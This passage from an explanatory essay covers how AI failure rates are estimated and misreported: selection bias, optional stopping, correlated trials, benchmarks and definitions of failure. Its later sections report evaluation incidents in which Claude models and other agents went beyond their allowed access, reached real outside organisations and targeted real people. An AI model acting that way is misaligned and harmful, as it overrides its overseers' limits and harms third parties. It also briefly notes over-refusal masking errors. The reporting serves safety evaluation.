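These numbers hold only if the tester planned one test and reported it. Developers rarely work that way, and several of their common habits make the published rate too low.

Suppose a developer tests five versions of an assistant on 4,000 trials each and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all five have a true rate of 10 bp, each will have four failures on average. But there is a 74% chance that at least one version will have two or fewer, which would let the developer report 5 bp or lower. On average, the winner's measured rate will be 4.6 bp, less than half its true rate. The winner is as good a choice as any of the others, but its failure count is no longer a fair estimate because the developer used that count to select it.

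Stopping when the count looks good has a similar effect. Suppose a developer wants to claim "below 1 bp" and plans 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure occurs, so the developer extends the test to 47,400 trials, then to 63,000 after a second failure. Each row of the table above has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is exactly 1 bp, but trying all three in turn raises that chance to about 9%. With no limit on extensions, the system would eventually pass, though it might take an extremely long time.

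The third habit is to patch the observed failures and retest on the same set. The invented developer fixes the two inputs that failed, runs the same 4,000 trials again and reports no failures, which seems to put the upper bound at 7.5 bp. If the true rate was 8 bp and the fixes work only for those two inputs, the rate on other inputs is still about 8 bp. If the fixes correct a general fault, the improvement could be large. Retesting on the old set can't distinguish these cases because the developer has already seen the answers.

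A fix can also make software worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that most models of debugging assume fixes are perfect, although a bad fix can do any amount of damage. Confidence in a fix comes only from running the software for a long time afterwards.

Restarting the count from zero after each fix is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 trials correctly needs 4,602 trials without a failure. If one trial fails and the assessor assumes that the fix changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229, and with two failures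 it is 13,855. A team that restarted after a single failure would finish by trial 9,204, and much sooner if the failure came early.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to set an acceptance rule before the test that states the number of trials, the number of failures allowed and what happens if the system fails the test. A developer can choose among versions or repair faults using one set of inputs, then run the final version once on fresh trials. In the example with five versions, the winner would average four failures in a fresh test of 4,000, like any other version.

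Developers who want to be able to stop testing early can use a sequential test, whose error calculation accounts for repeated checking. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score. In a test to distinguish 5 bp from 10 bp with a 5% risk of error each way, each failure adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 10/5) and each success subtracts 0.0005. The system passes if the score reaches −2.94 and fails if it reaches +2.94. With no failures, it passes after about 5,900 trials, and each failure delays that by about 1,400. If the true rate is 5 bp, the test takes about 17,000 trials on average, compared with about 31,000 for a test of fixed length with the same risks. The ordinary 95% interval is not valid after a sequential test, so the tester needs one designed for sequential data.

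### Rates too low to test

Some requirements are too strict for any practical test to confirm. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system whose probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be a poor basis for an estimate.

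Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. The first is to find and fix bugs, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

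The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the majority decide. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that testers would have to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which brings back the original problem.

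Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer begins with no opinion and sees software run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. Trials work in almost the same way. After 4,000 trials without a failure, an assistant has about an even chance of completing the next 4,000, but only a 0.4% chance of completing a day of a million requests. Debugging also has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

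Official guidance reflects these limits somewhat inconsistently. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never assumed that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 (1 bp) chance of failing each time it had to act. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

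A failure rate of 5 bp is still testable. Butler and Finelli exempt slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If software acts once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their calculation gives 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. Many AI systems are closer to this case, since a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. But Butler and Finelli also warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. And a developer would still need about 1.1 billion trials without a failure to show that a service with a million requests a day fails less than once a year.

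### Adding evidence from outside the test

The main reply to these arguments is that a tester usually knows something about the software before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues object that earlier calculations ignored such knowledge when they concluded that road tests would have to be impossibly long. They use conservative Bayesian inference to combine prior evidence with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion.

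For example, an assessor believes with probability *θ* that the true rate is no higher than 0.1 bp, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 bp. In the worst case, the favourable share of the prior sits at exactly 0.1 bp and the rest just above 1 bp, where the software is too unreliable but hard to catch. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

*θ*(1 − 0.00001)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − 0.00001)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − 0.0001)^*n*]

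An assessor whose prior belief is *θ* = 90% needs about 8,300 trials to reach 95% confidence, instead of the usual 30,000. With *θ* = 50% the assessor needs about 33,000, so the prior belief saves nothing, and with *θ* = 95% the assessor needs no test at all. Most of the saving comes from the prior belief, so the evidence for it needs as much scrutiny as the test.

Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an observer must more or less believe the claim beforehand. They doubt that a good development method can justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an 11/12 chance of succeeding in the next, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. They accept that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not very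 much.

Vague prior knowledge can make the conservative method require more trials than an ordinary Bayesian one. Salako and Muhammad took the uniform prior from the 46-trial example and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure rate. In one version, the number of trials needed rose from 4,602 to 46,861 with no failures, and from 13,855 to 75,760 with two failures.

One failure can also reduce confidence to zero, however many successes follow. In the example with *θ*, the worst-case prior after one failure puts the favourable share at a rate of exactly zero, where failures are impossible, so the failure rules out that whole share. To prevent this, Salako and Muhammad explain, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable *but not perfect*. The assessor needs evidence of imperfection even though probably every AI system is imperfect.

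Machine learning makes such evidence harder to get. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which also favours the conservative method, notes that most established ways of gaining assurance can't be used with machine learning, so test results matter more. An assessor can inspect the design of a small protection program, but can learn much less by inspecting a large neural network.

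The data must also be detailed enough for the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor with 4 errors in 50,000 decisions, or 0.8 bp. Two of the errors were unnecessary interventions and two were missed dangers. If the log records only the total, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

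Finally, the example with *θ* assumes that trials are independent, and a conservative prior does not protect against an error in that assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to badly misplaced confidence. If successes tend to follow successes, software that misses its target can still produce a long run without failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a sufficiently cautious assessor who allows for this may eventually become *less* confident as successes accumulate.

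## When trials are not independent

The hypothetical developer's 4,000 trials could be 200 prompts (the inputs given to the assistant) answered 20 times each. Testers often repeat prompts because generating another answer takes less work than writing another prompt. But an assistant that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again, so the repeated answers are not independent.

### The design effect

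The correlation ρ between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt is 0 when the outcomes are independent and 1 when every prompt either always produces a failure or never does. If the first answer fails, the chance that the second also fails is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall failure rate. When failures are rare, this is roughly ρ.

Suppose each prompt gets *m* answers, and the variance of a single outcome is *v*. If the answers were independent, the number of failures on a prompt would have variance *mv*. Correlation adds ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of answers, so the total is *mv* · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The factor by which the variance grows is the design effect:

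1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 20 answers per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 4,000 trials carry as much information as about 381 independent ones. If none of them failed, the upper bound from the rule of three is 3/381, or 79 bp, instead of 7.5 bp.

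| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 | 7.5 bp |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,051 | 15 bp |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 833 | 36 bp |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 381 | 79 bp |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 150 bp |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 nearly doubles the bound. In the worst case, when ρ is 1, the effective sample size is only 200, the number of prompts, and the bound is 150 bp.

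A tester can use this last bound without knowing ρ, as long as the prompts are independent. A prompt's chance of failing at least once in 20 answers is never lower than its chance of failing in a single answer, so an upper bound on the share of prompts with any failure is also an upper bound on the failure rate. If the developer's two failures came from different prompts, 2 of the 200 prompts had a failure and the upper limit of the exact interval is about 360 bp. If both came from the same prompt, only 1 of the 200 did and the upper limit is about 280 bp.

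### Why the correction is approximate for rare failures

The design effect corrects the variance, but a bound from a test with no failures depends on the probability that nothing fails. Two populations of prompts with the same failure rate and the same ρ can differ greatly in that probability.

Suppose a few prompts in a population fail half the time and the rest never fail. If one of the failing prompts is in the test, it will almost certainly fail at least once in 20 answers. If a test of 200 prompts, with 20 answers each, produces no failures, these prompts make up at most about 1.5% of the population, so the failure rate is at most about 74 bp. Now suppose that half of the failures come from prompts that always fail, and the other half from a tiny failure probability shared by every prompt. All 4,000 answers test that shared probability, so the same result puts the failure rate at no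 more than about 14 bp.

Both populations have a ρ of about 0.5, and every other pattern with that ρ gives a bound between theirs. The 79 bp from the formula is slightly too high for one population and more than five times too high for the other.

A test with no failures also can't provide an estimate of ρ, because every outcome is the same. If a test has two failures and they are independent, both would fall on the same prompt only about once in 210 tests, so finding them there is good evidence of clustering. If they fall on different prompts, each of those prompts passed on its other 19 answers. A prompt that failed half the time would fail exactly once in 20 answers only about once in 52,000 tests, so these two prompts probably fail rarely. But there could still be prompts that always fail and weren't among the 200. Without an estimate of ρ from earlier versions or similar tests, the developer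 has to use the worst case.

### One prompt, these prompts or all prompts

A developer might use the same 4,000 answers to estimate the failure rate on one prompt, on this fixed set of 200 prompts, or on the population the prompts came from. The table gives the 95% upper bound for each rate when none of the answers fail.

| Test | One prompt | Average over the tested prompts | Population, ρ = 0.5 | Population, worst case |
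|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, once each | 95% | 150 bp | 150 bp | 150 bp |
| 200 prompts, 20 times each | 14% | 7.5 bp | 79 bp | 150 bp |
| 200 prompts, 2,000 times each | 15 bp | 0.075 bp | 75 bp | 150 bp |
| 4,000 prompts, once each | 95% | 7.5 bp | 7.5 bp | 7.5 bp |

The 7.5 bp bound is correct for the 200 prompts in the test but not for customers, who will ask other things. Collecting 100 times as many answers per prompt lowers the bounds for one prompt and for the fixed set about a hundredfold, but it lowers the population bound only from 79 to 75 bp, or not at all in the worst case.

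Which rate matters depends on the use. A company that runs the same prompt every night needs the rate for that prompt, and a team that checks each new version against a standard set needs the rate for the set. Anyone who makes a claim about customers needs the population rate. To estimate that, 4,000 different prompts are much better than 200 prompts run repeatedly, if the developer is able to write and check that many.

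The reason is that the observed rate varies for two reasons. The developer happened to choose these prompts, and the assistant happened to give these answers. With *N* prompts, the variance of the observed rate as an estimate of the population rate is

(*v*/*N*) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*]

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by *m*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this reasoning for language models, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". In the paper's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, so ρ is one third. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. No number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

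Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how freely it departs from its most probable wording, just to make its answers less random. He makes an exception for testers who want to study the model at the new setting. In one of his examples, a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero turns questions that the model gets right some of the time into questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong, which triples the part of the variance that repetition can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also bias estimates of rare failures. If the model gives a one-word wrong answer to some prompt once in a hundred times, it will never give that answer at temperature zero, and the test will miss a failure that customers at the normal setting will see.

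### Clustered standard errors

With enough failures, a tester can allow for correlation without estimating ρ separately. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The ordinary formula adds up the squared deviation of each answer from the average. The clustered formula first adds the deviations within each prompt and then squares the total, so that failures on the same prompt reinforce each other. For an observed rate *r* from *n* answers, with *f* failures among the *m* answers to a given prompt, it comes to

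SE = (1/*n*) · √( sum over prompts of (*f* − *mr*)² )

For the developer's two failures, the ordinary standard error is 3.5 bp. The clustered standard error is also 3.5 bp if the failures came from different prompts, but 5.0 bp if they came from the same prompt.

The effect grows when failures cluster heavily. If 100 failures came from five prompts that each failed all 20 times, the relative standard error is about 45% (1/√5) instead of 10%, because only five distinct prompts failed.

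Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in related groups. The ρ in the last column is a rough estimate, calculated as if all groups in a test were the same size.

| Test | Questions and groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
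| RACE-H | 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 250 questions in 10 languages each | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |

The ratio of 3.05 for DROP, a reading test, corresponds to a design effect of about 9, so its 9,622 questions carried as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. This threefold difference came from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, attributes it to repeated answers to the same question. The formula is the same in both cases, but ρ may differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to repeated answers.

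Another method is to bootstrap whole prompts, keeping all 20 answers to each prompt drawn. If the developer's two failures came from one prompt, the interval runs from 0 to 15 bp. If they came from two prompts, it runs from 0 to 12.5 bp, as with the ordinary bootstrap. Miller considers resampling unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

Neither method is reliable when there are few failures. For two failures on one prompt, the textbook formula with the clustered standard error gives −4.8 to 14.8 bp, and both methods still give an interval of zero width when nothing fails. When only a few prompts fail, it is safer to count prompts and use the exact interval.

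### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark designed to include both repetition and related questions. It tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

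The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants, and each model answers each prompt repeatedly. The simplest score, pass@1, is the share of single answers that are correct. The strictest, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers every variant correctly every time. With four attempts at each variant, that means 16 correct answers out of 16. A more lenient score, family pass@4, requires the model to succeed only once.

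The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single answers and 100% on the lenient family score, but their strict family scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the Family Reliability Gap. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so even the most reliable model failed at least once on about one family in 13.

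A strict family score is bound to be lower than the score for single answers, since each family gives a model 16 chances to fail. If a model answered correctly 97% of the time and its failures were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The top five did much better than that, so their failures were concentrated in relatively few families.

The averages also show roughly how concentrated the failures were. At 97% accuracy, a family's 16 answers contain 0.48 failures on average. If 14.2% of families have at least one failure, those families must average about 3.4 failures each. One variant failing almost every time while the other three were fine would produce about that average, but so could occasional failures spread over all four variants. If every affected family had the same number of failures, ρ within families would be about 0.13 and the design effect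 about 3. Any less even pattern would make both higher.

Failures also clustered by type of task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols.

#### What a perfect score could show

If a future model answered each of the 544 prompts correctly four times, it would have 2,176 answers without a failure, and the rule of three would put its average failure rate on those prompts below about 14 bp. But for new families of the same kind, the evidence is 0 failures in 136 families, so the upper bound on the share of families with any failure is 3/136, or about 220 bp.

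Even the 220 bp bound is too low if the families are not independent. They cover 20 kinds of task, with 13 families on following constraints but only two on cause and effect. A model that can't count objects in a picture will probably fail in several counting families. If whole kinds of task succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 14%.

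The choice of questions also affects failure rates. Kelly and colleagues kept a first, or seed, prompt for a family only if at least one of five models failed on it at least once in four attempts. If each model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, the prompt has a 64% chance of passing this filter. At a failure rate of 5 bp, the chance is about 1%. The exam therefore consists mostly of prompts that some model fails fairly often, and its failure rates should be higher than those for easy questions in general. The filter may also be slightly unfair to the five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5), because it selected prompts partly on the basis of those models' mistakes.

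According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models have improved significantly on the exam over six months. The company has invited the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong. New questions will keep the exam difficult, but scores on different versions won't be comparable unless the models also answer the old questions.

Rewording a task can affect how well a model does it. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each of their tasks in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most recent models coped well on a customer-service test, but several did markedly worse on open-ended research tasks. A developer who tests one wording of each question has therefore sampled only one of the many ways customers might ask it.

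### Consistency across runs

Some researchers treat the agreement between repeated runs as a result in its own right. Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call outcome consistency for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. If *q* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores

(2*q* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same outcome, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two.

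Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changes in server load. They conclude that outcome consistency is low across all models, so an agent that can solve a task often fails on some runs.

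Princeton University publishes individual τ-bench results on its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with the same outcome every time | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
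| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 | 0.45 |

These percentages fit three runs per task rather than the five in the paper. For example, 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure.

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four times in five but scored almost as high for consistency as GPT-5.5, because an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent. Readers therefore need to see the success rate alongside the consistency score. The correlations suggest that the ρ of 0.5 used for the invented developer is realistic, but they come from only 26 tasks and from failures far more common than 5 in 10,000.

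Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent*, a summary page for GPT-5.5, gives an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The score combines consistency in outcomes, actions and use of resources. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

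Older figures for outcome consistency are lower and not comparable with these. *New Paper*, a summary of the first edition of the study, reports scores from 30% to 75%. In the final version, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the earlier calculation. An earlier set of results, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists scores from 0.31 to 0.77 for 13 agents. All are multiples of 1/26, as they would be if a task counted as consistent only when all five runs agreed. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists scores from 0.52 to 0.72 for 12 agents.

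The number of runs also affects the corrected measure. A task that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but because runs sometimes agree by chance, it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three.

Outcome consistency stops being useful at error rates of a few basis points. An assistant with a true error rate of 5 bp would average at least 0.998 whether its failures came from one prompt or from hundreds, because it would succeed every time on nearly every prompt. Reporting how many different prompts produced the failures is more informative.

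That number also matters for repairs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same identifiable tasks every run or on different tasks each time, and that only the first pattern allows targeted fixes. High correlation therefore makes a test less informative about the population but makes the faults easier to find. The hypothetical developer could run each failing prompt another hundred times. If about half of those answers fail, the fault is easy to reproduce and study. If none fail, the upper bound on that prompt's failure rate is still about 3%, but there is much less to repair.

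## How the definition of failure sets the rate

The developer's figure of 5 bp also depends on what the tester agreed to count as a failure. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to cancel one order, it tries to cancel three, and a filter blocks the extra cancellations. The customer has lost nothing, but the assistant made a mistake that could have harmed the customer. The tester has to decide whether to count it, and decisions like this can change the rate far more than chance does.

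### The parts of a definition

A tester has to choose whether to judge the final answer, the steps that led to it or the effect on the customer. If an assistant deletes a file by mistake, then notices and restores it, the result is correct even though one of the steps was wrong.

A definition of failure should state how severe an error must be to count. If even the smallest error counts, the rate may mostly reflect formatting slips rather than the deleted databases that worried Rabanser and colleagues. But 4,000 trials will usually contain no failures at all if only disasters count.

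The tester must also decide whether to count blocked attempts, because whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on other people and systems. The Federal Reserve's fraud figures leave them out, which suits a study of losses. Someone choosing between two AI models probably wants them counted, since the next user may not have the filter that blocked them.

Refusing a harmful request is usually correct, but refusing an ordinary one leaves a customer without help. A tester who counts only wrong answers as failures can get a very low error rate from an assistant that refuses anything difficult.

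An error rate can depend heavily on how abandoned runs are counted. Suppose 400 of 4,000 trials time out and the other 3,600 contain two failures. Counting the timeouts as successes gives 5 bp, leaving them out gives 5.6 bp, and counting them as failures gives 1,005 bp. Leaving them out is fair only if timeouts are unrelated to failure. That is doubtful for AI agents, because a long run gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong and is also more likely to hit a time limit.

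The last choice is the denominator. A trial in which the failure could not have happened lowers the rate without adding any evidence.

### One log, two rates

Suppose the developer's log of 4,000 trials looks like this:

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| Wrong action completed, and the customer lost money or data | 2 |
| Wrong action attempted, but a filter blocked it | 5 |
| Wrong answer, with no action attempted | 6 |
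| Refusal of an ordinary request | 4 |
| Run abandoned without a result | 3 |
| Correct result | 3,980 |

If only completed harm counts as failure, there are 2 failures and the rate is 5 bp. If every trial without a correct result counts, there are 20 and the rate is 50 bp. The exact 95% intervals, 0.6 to 18 bp and 31 to 77 bp, do not overlap. They account for chance under each definition but not for uncertainty about which definition to use.

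The developer can also reach 50 bp with the same two failures by leaving out the trials in which the assistant couldn't have lost anyone's money. Suppose only 400 of the trials asked it to change anything, and the rest were questions about things like opening hours. Two failures in 400 is 50 bp, with an interval of roughly 6 to 180 bp. A reader who sees only "50 bp" can't tell whether one request in 200 goes wrong in some way or one requested change in 200 costs the customer money.

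A developer can honestly report any of these rates if it states the definition. But a developer who chooses the definition after reading the log can pick the one that gives the lowest rate, which is as misleading as picking the luckiest of five versions.

### Anthropic's incident counts

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how far apart the figures can be when the events are real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review Anthropic began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find hidden data on a simulated network.

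The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. In each, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The three incidents involved six runs because four runs of one test affected the same organisation.

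Counting the three incidents in 141,006 runs gives a rate of 0.21 bp, and counting the six affected runs gives 0.43 bp. If Anthropic had repeated the faulty test another hundred times, more runs might have reached the same organisation, but they would still have counted as one incident. A rate per incident can therefore fall just because the tester repeats a faulty test. A rate per run doesn't have this problem, but it gives the test with four affected runs four times the weight of each of the others, although those four runs probably shared one cause.

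Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the numbers changed in September because the July search had missed the transcripts (written records) of some runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity and others from training. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

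Seven runs in 481 million is about 0.00015 bp. Anthropic had found one more affected run than in July, yet this rate is about 2,900 times lower. The rate fell because the new denominator included a huge number of transcripts from settings where such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because any model behaved better. Dividing seven by the old total of 141,006 would give 0.50 bp, but that would also be wrong, because the seventh run came from outside the set that Anthropic searched in July.

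Anthropic also built simulated tests that recreated parts of the incidents. In a test based on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, or 8,000 bp. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time.

| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 0.21 bp | How many separate incidents the July review found for its size |
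| 6 runs in 141,006 | 0.43 bp | The share of runs in the July review that were part of a known incident |
| 7 runs in about 481 million transcripts | 0.00015 bp | How rare known incidents were in a very broad collection of records |
| Roughly 80% of simulated runs | 8,000 bp | How often Mythos 5 acted harmfully in a scenario built to resemble its incident |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 50 million but don't contradict each other, and none of the figures is a general failure rate for Claude. Someone who wants to know how much of Anthropic's testing went wrong could use the third row. Someone planning to put Mythos 5 in a similar situation should pay much more attention to the last row, although Anthropic warns that behaviour in the simulation may not carry over to the real world.

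### Runs that had internet access

The most informative denominator for the seven runs would be the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had internet access, because a model without a connection could not have reached an outside organisation, however inclined it was to misbehave.

Anthropic's descriptions of its searches don't give the number of runs that had internet access. The 141,006 runs in July were those in which Anthropic believed Claude *could* have obtained access, and the company later found others. The wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, but a web address can appear in a transcript without any internet connection having been made. Seven affected runs would be a rate of 70 bp if 1,000 runs had access, but 0.7 bp if 100,000 did.

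Even this denominator could be narrower. In two of the three July incidents, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to real ones. The rate among runs with both an open connection and an unreachable target would be even higher. Each added condition makes the rate more useful for predicting what happens under those conditions, but leaves fewer runs to estimate it from.

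METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which may allow better counts. METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic is separate from this investigation and concerns the company's use of AI in research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains.

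*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs with seven models, all on versions of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. In 10 of the runs, a model went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations.

| What AISI counted | Number | Rate |
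|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| The same, Claude Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The same, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Runs with resulting harm that AISI could identify | 0 of 122 | 0% |

The first rate is the average number of actions per run, not the share of runs with an action. One run can contain several actions, so the rate could exceed 100%. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the count depends heavily on how AISI's reviewers divided that effort into separate actions.

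Mythos 5's 21% is nearly 5,000 times the 0.43 bp from Anthropic's July review. Some of that difference must come from the denominator, since all of AISI's runs had internet access. AISI also counted a wider range of actions, and Mythos 5 was only one of the models in Anthropic's review. In addition, a mistake in AISI's instructions for some runs led the agent to believe that it could complete the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope.

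In some runs, a mistake left the agents without instructions they needed. AISI reports that agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had those instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain everything. A tester who excludes the faulty runs should exclude all of them, including those in which the model behaved well, because removing only the runs in which it misbehaved would lower the rate for any model.

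The exact 95% interval for 9 in 43 is 10% to 36%. This is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. For the last row of the table, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on the share of runs with resulting harm. AISI cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

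### Rates from a chosen starting point

Some published rates come from replaying part of a run. After a failure, researchers can return to a point in the transcript and let the model continue from there many times. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the same unauthorised action in 83% of replays from one point in a transcript of the AISI incident, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

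This is a conditional rate, meaning the rate among cases that have already reached a certain stage. It is useful for comparing models because they all start from the same point. To turn it into a rate for whole runs, the tester would also need to know how often a run gets that far. If one run in 100 did, this situation would lead to failure in about 83 bp of runs. A model that rarely got into the situation would have a lower whole-run rate, but the replays can't show that.

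Conditional rates also depend on the exact starting point. In replays of one of its own incidents, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to use. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Replaying a run can show that it ended unusually well. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its unauthorised activity after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic resampled from that run, the model carried on in most cases. A tester who counted a run as a failure only if the model continued after reaching that conclusion would have recorded the original run as a success, although its outcome was probably luck.

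### Whether the model's reasons count

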